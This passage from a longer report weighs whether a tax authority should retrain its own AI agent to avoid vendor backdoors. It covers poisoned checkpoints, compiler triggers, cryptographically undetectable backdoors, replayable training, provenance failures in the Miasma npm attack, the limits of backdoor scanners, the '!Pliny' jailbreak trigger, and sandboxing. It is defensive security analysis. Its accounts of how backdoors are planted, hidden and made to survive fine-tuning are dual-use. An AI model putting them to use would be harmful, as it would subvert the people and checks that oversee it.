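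A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models built to behave normally until compilation slightly changed their arithmetic, which activated a backdoor. Retraining would replace a model that an attacker had prepared this way. But the paper also reports natural triggers in 31 of the 100 real-world models it examined, so an honestly trained model may have similar weaknesses.

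### Checkpoints and examples from other people

Training from scratch is expensive, so the authority might start from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights from someone else's training run. Microsoft researchers warn against trusting these. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned checkpoints and post-training datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

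An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive the buyer's own training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that training on clean worked examples greatly weakened backdoors in coding agents, but that later training with rewards often preserved what remained. They then strengthened a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model before handing the model over. After both stages of clean training, the backdoor worked 76% of the time, compared with 20% without the extra preparation.

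In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and the model did almost as well on that task as one that started from a clean checkpoint.

An attacker with access to the weights may be able to plant a backdoor without training anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to do this in an agent. The authority could detect later edits to its finished model by recording a hash of the weights as soon as training ends. But a hash of somebody else's checkpoint only confirms which checkpoint it is, not whether it was edited before it was hashed.

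### Models that vet the data for other models

Developers use other models to filter web text, label examples and write post-training data. An authority that rejected the vendor's model because it couldn't rule out hidden behaviour would then rely on several other models that might also have hidden behaviour.

Even an unusually transparent project depends on such models. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter model from the company Gensyn, built so that outsiders can check every step of its pretraining. About 80% of its training text came from two web collections whose makers had used trained classifiers to select pages. From one of them, Gensyn kept only the highest-scoring quarter or so of documents. Anyone can check that the model was trained on the resulting text, but this doesn't show whether the classifiers' selections can be trusted.

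The damage a compromised model could do depends on its job. A filter can only keep or discard documents, so an attacker would normally also have to plant text for it to let through. A model that labels examples can attach wrong answers to genuine questions. A teacher model that writes the examples has the most influence, since everything it writes goes into training. It may also pass on preferences that no reader would notice.

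Developers also increasingly use AI agents to write software, which could include the training code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested three coding agents that improve themselves by changing their own code and keeping the versions that score well on a benchmark. The researchers poisoned the benchmark so that it rewarded insecure code, and showed that an agent could then evolve into one that wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks. As with Thompson's compiler, the fault carried over into later work, although nobody had tampered with the original agent.

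### A second compiler as a check on the first

David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* answers Thompson's attack by showing how to use a second compiler to check a compiler against the source code that supposedly produced it.

1. They compile S with an unrelated compiler, T, to get a new compiler, B.
2. They compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
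3. They compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B will usually be different files, because T translates code in its own way. But if A came from S, both should do the same job, so compiling S with either should give the same result. In the simplest case, where A can reproduce itself from S, C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, C won't match it, unless T contains them too.

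T only has to be free of anything that would affect this test, even if it is untrustworthy in other ways. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

The authority can apply the same idea to its filters by discarding every document that any of three unrelated models flags. If one model is compromised and passes a poisoned document, the other two can still flag it. If each model wrongly flags 5% of clean documents, the authority would lose up to 15% of its clean data. The bigger problem is that the models may have been trained on the same web text, in which case they could share a backdoor or miss the same kinds of poison.

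To check the training system, two teams could train on the same corpus with different software and machines, then compare the weights. If the weights matched exactly, an attacker would have had to compromise both systems in the same way. But Wheeler's method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source, and training twice on the same data usually produces different weights.

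### Why two honest runs don't match

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine these in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that such differences can accumulate until two runs produce different weights and behaviour.

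Recording the random seed doesn't solve this. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports post-training runs that shared a starting model, a seed and a hardware set-up but didn't match exactly, because the seed controlled the order of the data but not the order in which the chips added numbers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers can use stricter settings to make training repeatable on one platform, but generally not across different chips or software versions. Repeatability on one platform isn't enough for Wheeler's kind of check, because a compromised system can give the same compromised result twice.

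The authority could accept small differences and look for large ones. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, divided a training job into short stretches and had several cloud providers repeat some of them from the same starting weights. Honest providers returned similar weights, while those that were also training in a backdoor returned weights that differed more. In a test where half of the providers were malicious, the team correctly identified 99.6% of them.

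Jia and colleagues tested this on classifiers and assumed that the providers didn't collude or use the same backdoor. The method also can't detect poison in the corpus, because every honest provider would learn from it and none would stand out.

### Training runs that outsiders can replay

Other researchers want the trainer to prove which data it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed tools for this, but Donaghy and colleagues argue that such methods give only probable answers and could miss a backdoor created by a few added examples. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) addressed the differences between machines by rounding intermediate results so that small errors don't build up.

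*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a calculation without seeing the private data in it. The proof shows that the finished model was produced from particular data, starting weights and training rules. Jia and colleagues think cryptographic methods of verifying training currently require far too much computation.

Donaghy and colleagues made the arithmetic identical on different machines. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip and works out the order of the data from the seed and the corpus alone. An outsider with one ordinary computer can therefore repeat a step that originally ran on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, and should get the same result. The company published the training data, a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

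Outsiders can learn a lot without repeating all 80,957 steps of the run. Suppose the company had secretly added 250 poisoned documents at random points. Someone who replayed eight randomly chosen stretches of 100 steps, about 1% of the run, would have a 92% chance of hitting at least one of the documents and finding a mismatch. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 chips, so one such chip could do this check in roughly two weeks. An attacker could reduce the risk of discovery by putting all the documents in one step, but Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents were less effective when packed closely together.

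The exact arithmetic made training about five times slower than an ordinary run on the same machines. With the same slowdown, the seven-week Soofi S run would have taken about eight months. Partly because training was so slow, Gensyn used only 400 billion tokens. Its model averaged 25.4% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9% for a similar model trained on ten times as much text.

This approach also has a weakness similar to the one Thompson described. Everyone who replays a step relies on Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the company describes as proprietary. Replaying the step on chips from different makers could expose a tampered chip, but a fault in the library could produce the same wrong answer on all of them. To rule that out, somebody would have to write a second library that follows the same rounding rules.

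A successful replay shows that the weights came from the stated corpus and procedure. Wheeler says his test similarly shows that people can judge a compiler by reading its source code. Programmers routinely review source code, but nobody can review a web-scale corpus in the same way.

### Which inputs are easier to check

Most of the other inputs are much smaller than the corpus, or the authority can avoid them.

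| Input | What there is to check | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order of examples | One seed and a short program | Draw the seed publicly and record every batch |
| Architecture | A short design and the code for it | Read it or write its own version |
| Starting checkpoint | Billions of numbers that nobody can interpret reliably | Start from random weights |
| Post-training examples | Often few enough to read | Read them and keep a record of who or what wrote them |
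| Training software and compilers | A lot of code, but many organisations use the same programs | Compare results from independent versions |
| Chips | Circuits that buyers can't easily inspect | Repeat some steps on chips from another maker |
| Teacher and filter models | Billions of numbers, as with a checkpoint | Use several unrelated models, or people where the task is small enough |

Teacher and filter models are the hardest to handle because they raise the same trust problem as the vendor's model. The authority could avoid using some of these models by having staff label documents and training a small filter on them from random weights. At a minute each, one person could label 10,000 documents in about a month. This filter might learn to recognise good writing or relevant subjects, but staff couldn't teach it to recognise poison they didn't know how to describe.

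## Whether data provenance is easier to assure than model integrity

Retraining makes sense only if the tax authority can check a corpus and a training run more easily than a vendor's weights. The authority wants model integrity, meaning that the weights came from the declared process and contain no planted behaviour. A signed record of where some text came from is much easier to get than proof that a model has no backdoor, but the comparison is unfair because the record doesn't show that the text is harmless. The table compares data and weights on the same three points.

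| What the buyer wants to know | Training data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this the file that somebody examined or released? | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| Origin: who made it, and how? | Partly, from records of sources and processing | Partly, from signed records of the training run or by replaying it |
| Harmlessness: will using it do damage? | Hard to know, because nobody can read it all and harmful text can look ordinary | Hard to know, because nobody can interpret the numbers reliably and tests can miss a trigger |

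### Hashes, signatures and incomplete records

Identity is slightly easier to check for weights than for training data, because there is less to hash. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. A processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second would hash the model in about half a minute. At roughly four bytes per token, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take the same core about 33 hours, which is still trivial next to the computation needed for training. The publisher can sign either hash so customers can confirm who released the file.

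The weights need to be checked more than once. Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, warns of model swaps, in which an attacker with access to the servers replaces the genuine weights with a poisoned version. No check on the training data would reveal a swap. Banerjee recommends regularly comparing the weights in use with a reference hash. Developers should also keep signed records of how they trained the model and on what data, with hashes from every stage. The authority would need these precautions for its own model as much as for a vendor's.

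Records of origin are often incomplete. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and had an error rate above 50%. A licence is one of the simpler things to record about a dataset, so records of who wrote each document are unlikely to be better.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders. It might name a big blog where an attacker had planted a comment, but it would probably leave out an attacker's own small website. A buyer could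 use it to learn roughly what data a vendor had used, but not to check individual documents.

### Malware with a valid record of origin

A malicious file can have a complete and accurate provenance record. One example is the Miasma malware, which spread in June 2026 through npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Many developers publish to npm through an automated workflow on GitHub. npm can then attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which code repository, workflow and code version produced the package.

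According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attack began on 29 May, when someone used a compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to the company's repositories. The attacker had gained access to the account through a malicious code editor extension. On 1 June the attacker published tampered versions of 32 Red Hat packages. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that these packages together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. Installing a tampered version normally also ran a hidden program that stole passwords and access keys and tried to infect more packages.

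Microsoft (2026) confirmed that the tampered packages had authentic provenance signatures. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"*, the attacker created temporary branches in three of Red Hat's repositories and rewrote the publishing workflow there. npm checked that each request came from the right repository and from a workflow with the right filename, but it didn't check the branch, so it accepted all 96 tampered versions. Its standard signature check then reported them as verified.

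For one package that SafeDep examined, the attestations linked the clean version to the repository's main branch and the tampered one to a branch called "oidc-4d5900f3", which no longer existed. A customer who accepted only packages from the main branch would have rejected the tampered version. Records of origin can therefore stop an attack, but only if someone decides beforehand which origins are acceptable and enforces that rule.

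Similar problems came up later in the year. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name publish to more than 1,500 packages. GitHub says it has released fixes. Exploiting this flaw is like buying a lapsed domain to replace the pictures in an index dataset, because in both cases people still trust a name that its owner has given up.

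Miasma spread through software packages, not training data, but a similar attack could also compromise signed models. An attacker who took over a vendor's training system could cause the vendor to sign poisoned weights. But records of origin are even less informative for web text. Red Hat could say which packages it had meant to publish, whereas a blog that accepts comments from strangers has no list of approved comments. Even a record that named a comment's author wouldn't show why they wrote it.

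### What a dishonest trainer can hide

It is hard to show that either data or weights are harmless, but someone who controls the training can hide a backdoor more thoroughly than someone who only writes training text. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company could then secretly sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by making tiny changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the amount.

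The company can build such a backdoor with digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. It adds a check to the model that treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature. A valid signature almost never occurs by chance, so the model behaves normally for ordinary applicants. For a paying customer, the company uses its key to calculate a valid signature and hides it in the application, and the check then changes the model's answer.

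This method works with any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Without the key, nobody could feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, even with access to the weights. But an expert who examined the weights might notice the signature check, because this method doesn't disguise it.

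Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that an expert couldn't detect even with the weights and the training data, though it works only in much simpler models. One of these uses random Fourier features. Its answer to an input x is the sign, positive or negative, of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

The trainer draws the g and b values at random, and training adjusts only the w values. A dishonest trainer instead draws g and b values that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding a small secret change to x then moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the sum and the answer. Telling the rigged values from random ones would be as hard as solving mathematical problems that cryptographers use to protect data against quantum computers.

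The dishonest trainer uses genuine data and follows the agreed training method except when drawing the random numbers. A buyer could therefore supply clean data, demand proof that the vendor ran the right program on it, and still receive a model with a backdoor. The authority can rule this out by training the model itself from a publicly drawn random seed.

These proofs don't show that a vendor could do the same with an ordinary language model. The undetectable backdoors are for networks with a single hidden layer whose random values stay fixed, but developers train every layer of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, provided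 the developer obfuscates the model after training (scrambles it so that nobody can work out how it reaches its answers). The authority could refuse to buy an obfuscated model.

Fine-tuning a bought model might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change during gradient descent, the standard training method. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning. In this extreme form, though, the buyer would probably notice that the model wasn't learning anything.

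They also suggest disabling a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This can work if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, and too much noise makes the model useless. It's also less clear how to add a little noise to a written request, where changing one word can change the meaning.

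### What someone who only adds examples can't hide

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data can't use all of these methods. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers poison consisting of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If 10,000 such examples teach a model to recognise new triggers, a defender who has 10,000 labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. If no efficient method can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, the attacker's training run can't learn it either.

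Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on a single position in the list. After training on 10,000 triggers and matching non-triggers, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate on new lists, and the defender's were 85% to 93% accurate. The other rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key. The attacker's models memorised most of the training examples, but on new lists both sides did about as well as guessing.

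This gives the authority only limited reassurance. Kaneko's defender has examples of the trigger, whereas the authority has none. An attacker also doesn't need an unbreakable rule, because a fixed phrase is easy to plant and hard to find. And the proof doesn't cover text the attacker has optimised to match a secret, or documents that state the rule in words, as Hu and colleagues' most effective poison did. Anyone who finds such a document can read the rule, but an attacker who can edit the weights doesn't have to leave that kind of evidence. Draguns and colleagues (2024), cited by Kaneko, built cryptographic calculations into a language model's weights to stop defenders from finding the trigger.

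### How far detectors have come

Most attackers probably won't use cryptography, and detectors for simpler backdoors are improving. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them, so the scanner prompts a model with special markers from its chat format and searches the output for possible triggers.

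The scanner then tests how the model responds to each candidate phrase. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the request and make its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, which makes the search easier. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

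The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it might suit a backdoor that runs a fixed command. But Microsoft tested it by adding backdoors to existing models, whereas a model backdoored during pretraining would also have gone through a lot of clean training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean training soon stopped strings similar to the trigger from setting off the backdoor, which would remove one of the scanner's clues. Microsoft says the scanner isn't a "silver bullet". The authority couldn't use it if the vendor offered the model only as an online service.

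Other tests show how much a detector's success depends on what the defender already knows. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 versions of six language models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In their scenario, the defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison.

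In the most successful method, the team tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on roughly 150 requests each, and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack in the main results, and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger. They kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks, phrases that can make even a clean model ignore its safety training.

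But the team had included the real trigger among the candidates. A defender can't try every possible phrase and would need luck to include it. Even a high score doesn't prove that a token is a planted trigger. In one poisoned model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most false alarms by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's weights and its behaviour, but they conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

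They also found that some attacks changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, with some raising it and others lowering it. The researchers could measure the change because they had trained a clean version of each model, which the authority wouldn't have for a vendor's model.

### Why text is easier to divide up and repair

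People can split up the work of checking a corpus much more easily than the work of checking a model. A thousand checkers can each read different documents and share what they find, although FineWeb would still be too long for them to finish. Giving each checker a thousandth of a model's weights wouldn't work, because a backdoor can depend on weights throughout the model.

Removing a poisoned document is also much easier than removing a backdoor from finished weights. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their poisoned models. When they removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text, the average success rate of backdoors that stopped models from refusing harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers more negative worked more often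 after the team deleted 90% of the parts, even though the models then did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. Deleting a document from the corpus avoids this damage, but the authority would have to retrain the model to benefit.

Having the corpus gives the authority another way to test the model. Banerjee suggests running the complete training data through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If a poisoned document contains the trigger, the test will expose the model to it. Training takes roughly three times as much computation as running a model over the same text, so the test for a seven-week training run like Soofi S's would take a little over two weeks on the same chips.

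The test requires an accurate record of the training data and some idea of what to look for, though Banerjee thinks only a few kinds of backdoor are dangerous. It could miss a trigger that never appears in the corpus, such as the secret phrase that Bouaziz and colleagues planted. Documents that already contain a malicious command are also hard to use in the test, because any good model might complete them correctly without having a backdoor. The authority would probably have to turn passages into requests and check what the agent does. Someone who buys a finished model usually can't run this test, because the vendor keeps the training data.

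### Who could have planted a backdoor

To judge the objection to retraining fairly, it helps to list who could plant a backdoor in each model.

| Who could plant something | Bought model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of web text | Yes | Yes, unless the authority leaves out web text |
| The vendor's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems | Yes | No |
| The authority's own staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems during training | No | Yes |
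| Data suppliers the vendor chose | Yes | Only if the authority uses them too |
| Data suppliers the authority chose | Only if the vendor uses them too | Yes |
| Makers of teacher and filter models | Yes, if the vendor uses such models | Yes, if the authority uses such models |
| Makers of training software and chips | Yes | Yes |

People who post text on the web can influence both models, so buying from a vendor doesn't remove that risk. Banerjee describes how a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator had posted so many successful jailbreaks on X that Grok 4, which xAI trained on posts from the site, learned to associate them with the name. Typing "!Pliny" then turned off the model's safety restrictions. As far as Banerjee knows, nobody did this deliberately, but it shows that public text can create a working backdoor in a major commercial model.

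A rough calculation shows when retraining reduces the risk. Let v be the chance that the vendor or its suppliers planted a backdoor, and s the chance that the authority's own staff or suppliers would. Let w be the chance that the bought model has a backdoor from web text, and w′ the chance that the retrained one would. If the risks are small and independent, and the risk from software, chips and other models is about the same in both cases, retraining is safer when

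s + w′ < v + w

If both models learn from the same web text with equally good filters, w and w′ are equal and cancel out. The authority then only has to decide whether it trusts its own staff and suppliers more than the vendor. To use invented figures, if v is 1%, s is 0.2%, and w and w′ are both 0.5%, retraining would cut the total risk from 1.5% to 0.7%. The objection is right that the web would still be a source of risk, but the bought model was already exposed to it.

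Retraining is most likely to help if the authority's own server administrators do the training, since they can already run any command on its servers and would gain little new power. A contractor would have much the same freedom to plant a backdoor as the vendor did. Buying private datasets adds more people to trust, and using the vendor's model to write training examples would mean trusting the vendor again. Choosing only well-documented sources would lower w′ but leave the authority with less text to train on.

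The filters may not be equally good either. A large vendor may have a team looking for poisoned data, while the authority may be training its first model. In that case w′ could be higher than w, and an honest, careful vendor's model might be safer than the authority's own. The calculation also treats all backdoors as equally harmful, but one that a vendor tailored to the authority could do more damage.

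### Controlling what the agent can do

Banerjee argues that protecting the training data matters most for keeping a model free of secret changes, and that the field needs ways to make corpora tamper-proof. Banerjee is less worried about outsiders who write web text, because they can't control whether it survives filtering and later training may weaken its effect. An insider can study the filters and write post-training data that gets past them, so an authority that retrains would need to watch its own staff and computer systems as closely as its web sources.

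Hu and colleagues also want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. They recommend preferring trusted sources, giving less weight to anonymous web text and screening for poisoned data. But they doubt that filters can catch enough of it, and they think it is more practical to control what the agent does once it is in use.

The authority could run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect other systems, and give it only the permissions it needs. It could restrict the agent to a list of approved commands or have staff confirm risky ones. It could also have a separate model check each action before the agent takes it. If the servers blocked downloads from unknown addresses, they would keep out the attacker's script, whether a vendor, an employee or a stranger on the web had planted the backdoor.

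These limits make the agent slower and less useful, and staff who approve hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them carefully. The limits also do less to prevent harm within the agent's permitted work. If the authority lets the agent write software, a backdoor could make it add a subtle security flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. Hu and colleagues find this particularly worrying. However, they tested only a fixed command and don't know whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such flexible behaviour as durably.
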